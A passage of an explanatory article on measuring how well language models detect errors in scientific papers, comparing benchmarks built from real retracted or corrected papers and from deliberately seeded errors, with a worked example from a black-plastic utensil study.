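# Seeded and real errors in scientific papers as tests of language-model error detection

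## What counts as an error, a catch and a false alarm

Scientific papers contain mistakes that their authors, referees and editors missed. Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find them. The usual test is to give a model a paper with a known error and see whether it objects to the error. Some researchers plant the error, while others collect papers whose authors have admitted one. The scores depend heavily on what the researchers count as a correct objection, as a short calculation about kitchen utensils shows.

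### The black-plastic calculation

In September 2024 Megan Liu, Sicco Brandsma and Erika Schreder published *From e-waste to living space* in *Chemosphere*. They had screened 203 black plastic household products for flame retardants that probably came from recycled electronics. To give a sense of scale, they estimated that someone cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one such chemical, BDE-209. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a reference dose for BDE-209, a daily amount unlikely to carry any health risk, of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Liu and her colleagues calculated this as 42,000 nanograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult, so the estimated intake seemed close to the reference dose.

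But 7,000 × 60 is 420,000, so the intake was about 8% of the reference dose, not about 83% as the paper had implied. Joe Schwarcz, director of McGill University's Office for Science and Society, found the mistake (Los Angeles Times, 2024) and worked through the calculation in the Office's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*. *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) then changed the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose to say that it "remains an order of magnitude lower".

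A reader can catch this error from the text alone, because the dose per kilogram, the body weight and the wrong product all appear in the same comparison. Checking it requires no knowledge of chemistry. A language model only has to identify the number that should be the product of the other two and redo the multiplication.

The same comparison contained another error that was much harder to see. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025), in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, a second notice under the same title, also withdrew the intake estimate of 34,700 nanograms a day. They had misread a formula in a 2018 study by other researchers, and the corrected intake is 7,900 nanograms a day, or under 2% of the reference dose. Redoing the multiplication would not have revealed this error. A checker would have had to compare the formula in the 2018 study with the way Liu and her co-authors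 applied it. Toxic-Free Future (2025), the advocacy group where Liu and Schreder work, dates the two corrections to 15 December 2024 and 3 July 2025. Between those dates, the public record listed only one of the passage's two errors. Lauren Young, writing in Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* in the week of the first correction, called the exposure estimate "still correct".

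### Flags, catches and misses

Suppose someone had given the original paper to a language model in January 2025 and scored the output against the one error then on record. Each specific objection the model raises is a *flag*. A flag that the reference dose should be 420,000 matches the known error, so it is a *catch*. If no flag concerns the multiplication, the result is a *miss*.

The model might also object to the units, mistaking equal amounts for different ones. The EPA's document gives the reference dose as 0.007 milligrams per kilogram and the paper gives it as 7,000 nanograms, which is the same amount. Lumley (2025), in *Black spatulas*, points this out and complains that both papers should have written 7 micrograms. Flagging the unit would be a *false alarm*, an objection to something that is not wrong.

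Suppose the model had objected to the 34,700 in January 2025. The flag would have matched nothing on the list, and a strict scorer would have marked it false. Six months later the authors conceded that the figure was wrong. An *unmatched flag* is one that corresponds to no error on the list. When it is scored, nobody knows whether it is a false alarm or a real error that the list left out.

To count, an error must be *substantive*, meaning that it could change a result or its interpretation. A wrong cross-reference to a table normally would not qualify. Toxic-Free Future maintains that neither correction affects the study's conclusions, and notes that the comparison with the reference dose appeared in neither the abstract nor the conclusion, though the 34,700 figure did appear in the abstract. That defence is reasonable for a study that set out to learn which chemicals the products contain.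 But the multiplication error made 34,700 look close to the reference dose when it was far below it, so the error is substantive even if the rest of the paper holds up.

In practice, it is not always clear which errors are substantive. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5, and human experts confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported in published machine-learning papers. The checker marked 76 of the 263 as potentially substantive and the experts marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

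### Recall and precision

Two ratios summarise how a model did. *Recall* is the share of known errors that the model flags. *Precision* is the share of the model's flags that are correct, under some stated definition of correct. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, write them in the standard notation:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

A true positive (TP) is a flag that matches an error, a false negative (FN) is an error that no flag matches, and a false positive (FP) is a flag that matches no error.

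In a hypothetical test, ten papers each contain one known error. A model raises 20 flags, and 6 of them match known errors. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If only matches count as correct, precision is 6 out of 20, or 30%.

That leaves 14 unmatched flags. Suppose an expert checks them and finds that 9 point to real errors that weren't on the list and 5 are false alarms. Precision is now 15 out of 20, or 75%, only because the definition of "correct" has changed. Updating recall to 15 out of 19 would overstate it, because the 9 errors were added only after the model found them, and the list still lacks any unlisted errors the model missed.

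Published studies count false alarms differently. Son and colleagues tested models on 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged, and counted any flag that matched none of the 91 as false. The best model, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3, had a precision of 6.1% and a recall of 21.1%. In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues instead had people judge on its merits each of the 316 flags that their GPT-5 checker had raised on 60 papers. The reviewers confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

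The models, papers and kinds of error also differ, so nobody can attribute the whole gap to scoring. But scoring against a list can keep measured precision low. In Son and colleagues' collection, 76 of the 83 papers have only one listed error. A model that raises five flags on one of these papers can reach at most 20% precision, even if all five are right. Son and colleagues defend their rule by saying their case studies suggest that genuine errors outside the list are "highly unlikely". But a list based on the black-plastic paper's first correction would have been incomplete for more than six months.

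Recall has a less obvious form of the same problem. Bianchi and colleagues define it as the share of all actual mistakes in a paper that the checker finds, which nobody can compute without knowing all of them. They instead measured the share it found of 90 mistakes they had inserted, which was 60.0% for the GPT-5 checker. That is a fair estimate for mistakes like the inserted ones, but we can infer little from it about how many of the papers' own mistakes the checker missed.

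Recall is easier to measure than precision because it requires only a list of known errors, whereas a reliable precision figure requires a competent person to judge every flag. Some tests measure only recall. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of 100 planted errors, reports what the systems caught but does not measure their false positives.

### Why nobody can count the true negatives

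Textbook classification has a fourth quantity, the true negative, which is an item that is fine and isn't flagged. If a spam filter blocks 9 of 900 legitimate emails, its false-positive rate is 1%. The denominator, 900, is easy to get because emails can be counted and each one is either spam or not.

A paper does not divide up this way, because there is no fixed list of its correct statements. In the black-plastic study, they could be its sentences, its numbers, or every comparison a reader could draw between two numbers. Five false alarms would give a rate of 1% if the paper were counted as 500 correct sentences, but 0.1% if it were counted as 5,000 checkable claims, with no change in the model. The formulas above therefore leave out true negatives. Specificity and overall accuracy both need true negatives, so they have no clear meaning at the level of single statements.

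Researchers can get countable units back by treating each whole paper as one item, sound or unsound. They then need papers that are sound, and these may be scarce. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published machine-learning papers, or 99.2%. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake in far fewer: between 23.8% and 36.0%, depending on the venue. Some of those flags are surely wrong, so neither range is a count of real errors. The difference between them still shows that the *base rate*, meaning how common errors are in the papers under examination, has no value until someone specifies the kind of error. (It also affects how far a reader should trust any single flag.)

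### Three quantities with one name

"False-positive rate" and "false-alarm rate" can each mean at least three different things unless people agree on the denominator. In the invented test above, 5 of the 20 flags were false alarms. Suppose the researchers also run the model on ten other papers they have good reason to think are sound, and it flags something in 4 of them.

| What the phrase may mean | Calculation | Result |
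|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are false | 5 false alarms / 20 flags | 25% |
| Share of sound papers flagged | 4 papers flagged / 10 sound papers | 40% |
| False alarms per paper | 5 false alarms / 10 papers | 0.5 |

The share of flags that are false alarms and the number of false alarms per paper can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model raises 100 flags on ten papers, 10 of them false alarms, and under a more cautious set-up raises 40 flags on the same papers, 6 of them false alarms. The share rises from 10% to 15%, while the number per paper falls from 1 to 0.6. An author who has to answer every objection would prefer the more cautious set-up, but someone deciding whether to believe a given flag might prefer the first.

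Often the reader gets no definition at all. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports a false-alarm rate of around ten percent for The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort, inspired by the utensil study, to check papers with language models. The article doesn't say what the rate is a percentage of. It could mean that one flag in ten is wrong, which would be impressive, or that one sound paper in ten is wrongly flagged, in which case false flags could easily outnumber correct ones.

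From here on, "precision" always comes with a definition of a correct flag. If every flag has been judged right or wrong, the share of flags that are false is 100% minus precision. The other two quantities are called "share of sound papers flagged" and "false alarms per paper". The term "false-positive rate" appears only where researchers use it themselves, with their denominator stated.

### Where the known errors come from

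All of these measures start from known errors, which are either seeded or real. A *seeded error* is a flaw that researchers deliberately insert into a paper, so they know exactly where and what it is, but it is artificial. A *real error* is one that the paper's authors made and that a withdrawal, retraction, correction or expert check later confirmed. The list of known real errors in any paper is probably incomplete.

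Seeded tests still partly have the second weakness, because a *clean copy*, the version of a paper with no inserted error, may contain its authors' own errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) seeded errors only into papers that had passed peer review at a major conference, partly because a model might otherwise find one of a paper's own errors and lose credit for missing the planted one. They also warn that papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, which are a common source of real errors, may contain errors besides the one given as the reason for withdrawal.

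## Collecting real errors from withdrawn, retracted and corrected papers

Authors who withdraw a paper from arXiv can leave a comment explaining why. Researchers make a test item by giving a model the version from before the withdrawal and using the comment as the answer key. Journal retractions and corrections can be used the same way, but most of their notices make poor answer keys.

One error that works as a test comes from Son and colleagues' benchmark. A 2024 paper on climate policy applied a standard formula for the heating effect of carbon dioxide, 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where C₀ and C are the concentrations before and after. The author used the base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one, which made the result about 2.3 times too small. The paper includes both the formula and the wrong numbers, so a checker can find the error from the paper alone.

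### Why most retractions are unusable

The most common obstacle is that withdrawal notices are too vague to score a model against. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, give the example "This paper has been withdrawn due to some mistakes", which doesn't identify the errors a model should find.

Zhang and Abernethy measured how often withdrawal comments identify the error, using WithdrarXiv, a dataset that Delip Rao and three colleagues released in December 2024. It holds about 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv by September 2024, with the authors' comments and a category for the reason each was withdrawn. The largest category, critical errors of fact or method, has 6,018 papers. Zhang and Abernethy had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the comments on these papers and keep those that clearly specified the error. That left 2,190,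 or 36%.

They then checked the 2,190 by hand and kept 1,225. They removed duplicate versions, papers not in English and cases that Gemini had misclassified. They also removed papers whose comments all cited "a crucial sign error in equation 1", apparently a template that arXiv once supplied. Finally, they excluded errors that no reader could find from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the code, unreliable raw data, a mistake in a paper the argument relied on, or a later observation that contradicted the result.

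Vague withdrawal comments also hamper tests that aren't about errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a test set of mathematics papers that authors withdrew because someone had already proved the result. Only 12 of the 26 usable papers had a comment naming the earlier work.

Flaws that can't be detected from the paper alone are a bigger problem with journal retractions, which often result from misconduct. Fabricated measurements can look just like real ones, and only someone who has both articles can spot an image reused from one in the other. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) tallies the reasons for 12,651 retractions, mostly in health and biology. The notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts) or manipulated peer review in 22%, duplicated or manipulated images in 17%,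 plagiarism in 11% and fabricated or falsified data in 7%. The shares overlap because many notices give several reasons. In WithdrarXiv, the critical-error category makes up about 43% of the papers, so arXiv withdrawals seem to be the richer source of errors, though the two sets of categories don't match exactly.

Finally, the authors may not agree that they made a mistake. This matters most for PubPeer, a website where readers, often anonymously, criticise published papers. A comment there is only an accusation, which the authors may contest or never answer. Son and colleagues kept a comment only if the authors had explicitly conceded the point, because many of the papers concern questions that researchers still debate. This makes the answer key reliable but biases the collection towards mistakes that authors will admit. Cases where authors faked their data or ignored their critics are likely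 to be missing.

### How 27,000 reports became 83 papers

Son and colleagues published their benchmark, SPOT, in May 2025. They drew on WithdrarXiv's critical-error category and on PubPeer, which they searched first by single letters and then by common words from the titles those searches returned. They also tried the medical and biology preprint servers, medRxiv and bioRxiv, but gave up after retrieving 1 paper from medRxiv and 13 from bioRxiv.

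OpenAI's GPT-4o first filtered the reports, keeping only those that unambiguously pointed to a particular section, figure, equation or table. This left 1,855 reports from WithdrarXiv and 25,378 from PubPeer. A second pass removed reports that a reader could check only with outside material, such as another paper's images or an external dataset. The researchers then discarded papers from before 2024 because of what models may have seen in training. These two steps left 58 WithdrarXiv papers and 215 PubPeer papers, about 1% of the earlier pool.

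Next, the authors had to have admitted the error. For PubPeer this meant a reply acknowledging it, while a withdrawal by the authors counted as an admission in itself. Human annotators, including some benchmark authors, then checked that each error was self-contained, identifiable and acknowledged. They also retrieved the archived PDF to confirm that the error was still visible. A second group audited the annotations. The final set has 83 papers and 91 errors.

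Son and colleagues converted the PDFs with software so that every model would get the same text and images. In pilot runs, the software garbled some of the mathematics, and the models reported the garbled symbols as mistakes in the papers. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 correct the converted text and checked every page by hand. Anyone who runs a checker on converted PDFs without similar care will get false alarms.

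Of the 91 errors, 37 are faulty equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures, and 18 are data inconsistencies, where numbers in the text, tables and figures do not match. The remaining nine consist of four errors in statistical reporting, three misidentified reagents and two flaws in experimental set-up. Fifty-nine of the errors led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction, and most of the retractions involved equations or proofs.

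These proportions partly reflect a choice by Son and colleagues, who removed some duplicated figures because they dominated the early collection. Some models caught none of the duplicated figures, so overall recall on SPOT depends on how many the researchers kept.

### What the models of spring 2025 found

Son and colleagues ran ten models on SPOT, eight times each. Recall was highest for o3, at 21.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10.1%. The table shows the top five models. "Four runs" means the share of errors that a model caught at least once in four attempts.

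| Model and version | Recall, all errors | Equations and proofs, one run | Equations and proofs, four runs | Duplicated figures, one run | Duplicated figures, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 21.1% | 33.6% | 67.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025 preview) | 10.1% | 11.8% | 38.4% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 6.0% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 16.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on (February 2025) | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 10.6% | 34.9% |
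| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off (February 2025) | 5.8% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 8.8% | 25.1% |

The other five models, from Google, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team, all had recall below 2%. The four-run figures in the table come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures, such as 62.6% for o3 on equations.

The models rank in almost the opposite order on the two most common kinds of error, which the overall ranking doesn't show. o3 caught a third of the mathematical errors in a single run but none of the 27 duplicated figures in any of its eight runs. GPT-4.1 caught almost none of the mathematical errors but did best of the ten models on the duplicated figures.

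This split may have more to do with how each company trained its models than with reasoning itself. Son and colleagues interpret it as a weakness of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better on duplicated figures with its reasoning mode on than off, and reasoning barely helped it with equations.

The length and clutter of a full paper also accounted for some of the misses. For 36 of the non-mathematical errors, the researchers gave the models only the page containing the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall rose by 13.5 percentage points and o3's by 8.5. In another test, they removed all the images and tested the models on 48 errors that a reader can detect from the text alone. GPT-4.1's recall rose from 0.5% to 8.4%, but o3's fell from 34.6% to 25.7%, so the images had apparently been helping o3.

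The eight runs also show how inconsistent the models were. For each error, Son and colleagues computed a "confidence" score from the number of runs in which the model found it, not from the model's own estimate of its certainty. Most scores were close to zero. Of 498 pairings of a model with a paper, only two reached the maximum, both with o3.

Even so, o3 found some errors repeatedly and missed others every time. By a measure nearly identical to recall, it found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% in four. If every error had independently had an 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%. Repeating the run therefore helps less than the single-run score suggests.

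### A 2026 run on the mathematical errors

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google (2026) tested a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on part of SPOT. They used the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer-science papers, 26 papers in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own, given each paper once, caught 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%). Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs on the same model, caught 26 (89.7%). PAT splits each paper into segments, spends more computation on the harder ones and merges the resulting reports.

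Jayaram and colleagues at Google compare these scores with the original best on SPOT, 21.1%. This overstates the new systems' advantage, because 21.1% is o3's recall on all 91 errors, including the duplicated figures it never caught. On equations and proofs alone, o3's recall was about 34% in one run. They also scored answers differently, using a grader that accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, and one of them audited its decisions. They say their numbers are not directly comparable with SPOT's.

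I think the rise from 34% to 55% and then to 90% very likely reflects some real progress, but nobody can say how much of it is due to the looser grader. The subset contains no duplicated figures, so these results don't show whether newer models have got better at detecting them.

### A larger set with less certain answers

SPOT is small because its makers used only recent papers and checked each error by hand. Zhang and Abernethy's WithdrarXiv-Check, from the same month, is larger, with 1,225 withdrawn papers, but the papers go back to 2007 and no specialist verified the errors. Zhang and Abernethy tested models on a random 245 of them, about half in mathematics and most of the rest in physics and computer science.

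Each model could report up to five critical problems per paper. It scored a hit if two judge models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that one of them was exactly the problem described in the authors' comment. The researchers gave the models each paper twice, first as a PDF and then as LaTeX source. Costs are per paper, at June 2025 prices.

| Model (spring 2025) | Hit rate, PDF | Cost, PDF | Hit rate, LaTeX | Cost, LaTeX |
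|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | $0.064 | 50.6% | $0.077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | $0.157 | 36.3% | $0.217 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | $0.033 | 34.7% | $0.052 |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | $0.038 | 38.8% | $0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | $0.159 | 24.1% | $0.133 |

At these prices, running o3 over all 245 PDFs would have cost about $16. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost more than twice as much as o3 and found fewer of the errors, and the cheapest model almost matched it. Claude scored low with PDFs largely because it reported no problems in 64.9% of the papers. It did much better with LaTeX, which suggests that its low score was partly due to how it read the PDFs.

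The same version of o3 scored 48% on WithdrarXiv-Check and 21% on SPOT. Most of that gap probably comes from the kinds of error in each dataset. WithdrarXiv-Check is mainly mathematics and physics, and o3 scored 34% on SPOT's equations and proofs. The matching rules could explain some of the rest, because SPOT also required the model to give the error's correct location. The papers in WithdrarXiv-Check are also older, which could explain some of the gap if their withdrawals were in o3's training data.

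Their main caveat is that a comment such as "withdrawn due to a crucial error in Lemma 2" passes the filter because it gives a location, even though it doesn't describe the error. If a model objects to a step in Lemma 2, the judge can't tell whether the model found the authors' error, found a different one, or misread a correct step. In one case, the authors' comment placed the error in equation 13, and the model reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation. The Gemini judge called it "extremely likely" that the two were the same. The hit rate for o3 on the PDFs would have been 80.4% with Gemini as the only judge and 50.2% with o3 as the only judge.

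Zhang and Abernethy add that some authors may have given inaccurate reasons for withdrawing, and that some errors may be undetectable from the manuscript. In either case, even a perfect checker would score below 100%.

In a later study, *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) ran four automated reviewing systems on the same test set and showed that vague comments can even change which system scores highest. One withdrawal comment cited "a flaw in Lemma 9". Their own system had written that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established", particularly that of an intricate algorithm in Lemma 9. The judge model did not count this as an exact match, so Teo and colleagues scored everything a second time, accepting any objection to a similar problem.

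| Reviewing system | Exact match | Similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| AI Reviewer | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| LLM-Review | 2.4% | 5.2% |

AI Reviewer beats AgentReview under the first rule and loses to it under the second. Neither rule is obviously right, because a system loses credit under the strict rule for being more specific than the authors were and gets credit under the loose rule for casting vague doubt on the flawed lemma.

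All four systems scored well below o3's result from 2025, even though the study appeared in October 2026. This doesn't mean that models got worse. The best of the four ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and the others on versions of OpenAI's GPT. The systems also had to write a full referee's report with strengths, weaknesses and a score, whereas Zhang and Abernethy asked only for critical errors. Teo and colleagues' system reads at most ten pages of a paper's main text, and the median paper in the test set has 14 pages, so some of the errors may have been on pages it didn't read.

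### Did the model find the error or remember it?

A model that objects to Lemma 9 may have worked through the lemma, or its training data may have included the withdrawal comment or a later version of the paper with the lemma repaired. Researchers call it *contamination* when the training data includes the test or its answers. A contaminated score overstates how well the model would do on a new manuscript, which has no withdrawal comment or corrected version yet.

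Web search is the most direct way for a model to find the answer, and the easiest to block. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no search tools, and Teo and colleagues switched off their system's literature search for this test, both because a model might find the comments online. But PAT uses Google Search in its final stage to catch invented references and theorems, and Jayaram and colleagues don't mention turning it off when they describe the SPOT test. Plain Gemini 3.1 Pro is a single model call without that stage, so its 55.2% is less likely to include answers found online.

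It is harder to rule out that models remember the papers or their retractions. Zhang and Abernethy argue that this is unlikely to matter much, because models see most documents only a few times in training, among an enormous number of others. There is now some direct evidence on whether the papers and their retractions are in the training data and whether models can recall them.

Retracted papers are often in training data, but usually without any mention of the retraction. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts for training language models, and found about 12,200 (one in three). Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, checked a sample of these and found no mention of the retraction in the collection for 79% of them. If other companies' training data are similar, a model is more likely to have been trained on a flawed paper presented as sound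 than on its retraction notice. That could make the paper's errors harder for the model to detect, though nobody has tested this.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models could recall retractions by asking them directly. He gave three open-weight models, running without internet access, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%.

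When Thelwall put the same question about some 34,000 full-text articles that had not been retracted, the models wrongly labelled them as retracted in only about 0.1% of their usable answers, so the correct identifications were not lucky guesses. The three models also tended to identify the same articles. Even when they correctly identified a retracted paper, the reasons they gave were usually partly or completely wrong. For a famous claim of near-room-temperature superconductivity, Gemma 3's answer cited fabricated data, but the journal's notice concerned the provenance of the materials and how the measurements had been processed.

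To score on SPOT or WithdrarXiv-Check, a model has to identify the specific flaw, so vaguely recalling that the paper had a problem is not enough. Thelwall's cases were also famous, and models should have memorized less about obscure withdrawn preprints. I therefore doubt that memory accounts for much of the 2025 scores, but the evidence is indirect. Thelwall tested neither o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro, and larger models may have memorized more. Training on a corrected version of a proof could also help a model find the error, even if the model cannot report that the original was withdrawn.

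A date cut-off is a more dependable safeguard. If the authors' notice appeared after a model's training data ended, the model cannot have learned of the error from that notice. Son and colleagues applied the cut-off to the papers themselves, which is stricter because a notice can't come before the paper it concerns. They made exceptions for three papers that first appeared before 2023, because the first error notices for these papers dated from March 2024.

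This protection is incomplete. SPOT chose 2024 with GPT-4o's training data in mind, but most of the models it tested were newer. The protection also weakens over time, because SPOT's annotations have been public since May 2025 and any model trained on text from after that date may have seen them. This is another reason for caution about the 2026 scores.

Cut-offs also exclude many errors. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found a median delay of two years between publication and retraction for articles published from 1980 to 2014. A benchmark limited to papers from the past year or so therefore misses most of the errors that will eventually be found in them, which helps explain why so few of the 27,000 reports remained. The errors it does include were noticed quickly and may well be easier to find than those that go unnoticed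 for a decade. If so, a recent benchmark would overstate recall even without contamination.

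## Inserting errors into sound papers

Researchers who insert an error into a sound paper don't have to wait for authors to notice and admit a real one. They can use last month's papers, and no model's training data can include a discussion of the inserted error. But someone has to invent the error, and how they do it affects the scores.

### Thirteen miniature papers

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, wrote 13 short computer-science papers, each containing a problem, some claims and one deliberate error. One of their prompts included a worked example in the same style, a fictitious paper claiming that any method of searching a sorted list of m numbers needs at least √m comparisons in the worst case. The claim is false because binary search, which halves the list at every step, needs only about log m.

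They gave the papers to OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2023, using three prompts and collecting three answers to each. An error counted as found if any of the nine answers identified it. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors and raised false alarms on two papers. The six papers where it failed all lacked a complete proof of the false claim, so GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to find the error. Eight other models, including Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMa, found none of the errors.

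In a small pilot, GPT-4 gave much more useful answers to a targeted question, such as whether the paper contained an error, than to a request to "write a review". This was the finding that later researchers took up, and it may partly explain why the review-writing systems that Teo and colleagues tested did so much worse than o3 on withdrawn papers.

### How FLAWS is built

Xi and colleagues published their FLAWS benchmark in November 2025. They started with 623 papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), choosing recent ones so that models were less likely to have seen the originals in training. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then worked through all the papers separately. The procedure was the same for both:

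1. The model lists the paper's main falsifiable claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds, and explains what is now wrong. The prompt asks for a realistic conceptual mistake that a reader can detect from the text alone, but not easily.
3. A fresh instance of the model rejects invalid edits, such as those that only point out a weakness the paper already had.
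4. Another fresh instance rejects any error that it expects a language model to find more than about 20% of the time.
5. Software inserts the new passage into the paper's LaTeX source. It drops the error if the passage that the model claims to be replacing doesn't closely match anything in the paper.
6. The model receives the altered source, along with the information that someone has tried to break a claim, and looks for the error. If it succeeds, the researchers discard the error.
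7. The researchers compile the altered source into a PDF. If a paper still has several errors, each in its own copy, they pick one at random.

| Errors remaining | Written by GPT-5 | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As first written | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| After the validity check | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| After removing errors predicted to be easy | 1,722 | 3,373 |
| After removing misquoted passages | 1,358 | 2,971 |
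| After removing errors the model found itself | 632 | 1,560 |
| After compiling the PDFs | 468 | 1,287 |
| After choosing one per paper | 265 | 448 |

The benchmark therefore has 713 pairs of a paper and an error, about 5% of the 13,179 errors that the two models wrote.

### An example

One of the altered papers is about collusion rings, groups of reviewers who bid to review each other's conference submissions. It claims that colluders can get themselves assigned to as many as 30% of their targets without any detection algorithm noticing. The assignment depends on a score for each pairing of a reviewer with a paper, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the formula for that score:

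original: S = ½ × T × 2^b

altered: S = ½ × T + 0.1 × b

T measures how well a submission's text matches the reviewer's expertise, and b is 1 if the reviewer bid on the submission and 0 if not. The average T in one of the paper's datasets is 0.52. At that value, both formulas give 0.26 without a bid. A bid raises the score to 0.52 under the original formula but only to 0.36 under the altered one. Gemini explains that such a small bonus would often fail to outweigh ordinary differences in expertise, so the method as described no longer supports the 30%.

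Gemini 2.5 Pro later searched the PDF for errors and returned four passages, none of which contained the altered formula. xAI's Grok 4 returned seven, and the sixth contained it.

The prompt requires an error that a reader could establish from the paper alone, and this one may not qualify. The altered formula doesn't contradict anything nearby. A careful reader might suspect that 0.1 is too small, but to confirm it they would probably have to rerun the assignment or look up the conference's formula, which the paper says was the basis for its own.

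Human annotators checked 59 errors from each model and judged 57 of GPT-5's and 53 of Gemini's to be valid. The invalid ones mostly restated an assumption or pointed out an existing limitation. If the same rates hold for the whole benchmark, about 55 of the 713 errors are invalid, and a perfect checker might score only about 92%.

### What the five models found

Xi and colleagues gave five models the PDFs and asked each for up to ten passages containing serious errors, most serious first. A planted error counted as caught if one of the model's passages matched text affected by it. The table shows the share of errors caught when only the first one, three or ten passages count.

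| Model (autumn 2025) | First passage | First three | First ten | Typical number returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5's lead comes from making more guesses. It is 3.5 percentage points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to three passages per paper and 19 points ahead with up to ten, but Gemini usually stopped at four. A person using GPT-5's longer lists would typically have to check nine passages per paper, and in about six papers out of ten, none of them would be the planted error.

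On 115 errors inserted into papers from areas of computer science outside machine learning, GPT-5 again scored highest, at 46.3%, and no other model reached 30%.

### What the difficulty filter does to the score

GPT-5's 39.1% recall was on errors that Xi and colleagues selected for being hard to find. They discarded errors that the writing model predicted would be easy to find, then those that it actually found. Recall on all the errors the models wrote would almost certainly have been higher.

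Their counts give a rough idea of how much higher. At step 6, GPT-5 looked for 1,358 of its own errors that it had predicted would be hard, and it found 726 (53%). The benchmark's GPT-5 errors all come from the 632 it missed. When GPT-5 tried again on the 265 that reached the final set, it found 30.9%. If it had found the same share of all 632, its two attempts would have caught about 68% of the 1,358. This estimate excludes the 7,383 errors that GPT-5 had already rejected as too easy.

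This is only an approximation, because conditions differed between the two attempts. In the first, GPT-5 had the LaTeX source and knew that someone had tampered with a claim. In the second, it had only the PDF and a general request to find serious errors, but the rule for counting a catch was more lenient. Still, the same model writing the same kind of error can score 31% or 68% depending on which errors the researchers keep.

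The filter also changed the mix of errors in the benchmark. GPT-5 classed 2,186 of its valid errors (24%) as implementation mistakes, such as a mismatch between the theory and the experiment. Only 96 of these passed the easiness filter, making up 6% of GPT-5's share of the final set. In a sample the researchers checked, most of the rejected errors were trivial mathematical mistakes, direct contradictions within the paper, obviously unworkable methods or violations of well-known principles.

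This filter would probably have excluded the multiplication error in the black-plastic study. Excluding such errors is reasonable if the aim is to rank strong models, since an error they all catch doesn't separate them. But someone deciding whether to run a checker on their own draft would also want to know how often it catches errors like 7,000 × 60 = 42,000, which FLAWS doesn't measure.

GPT-5 rejected 81% of its own valid errors as too easy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 16% of its own. All five models then found fewer of GPT-5's remaining errors than of Gemini's. Xi and colleagues leave open whether GPT-5 writes harder errors or just discards more of the easy ones.

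### Many errors in one paper

A benchmark without such a filter points to the second explanation. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) used 220 papers that three leading AI conferences had selected for talks in 2025. Several models rewrote each paper, inserting 10 to 20 errors per copy from eight categories that range from honest mistakes to misconduct. Quality control removed failed or implausible errors, leaving more than ten per paper.

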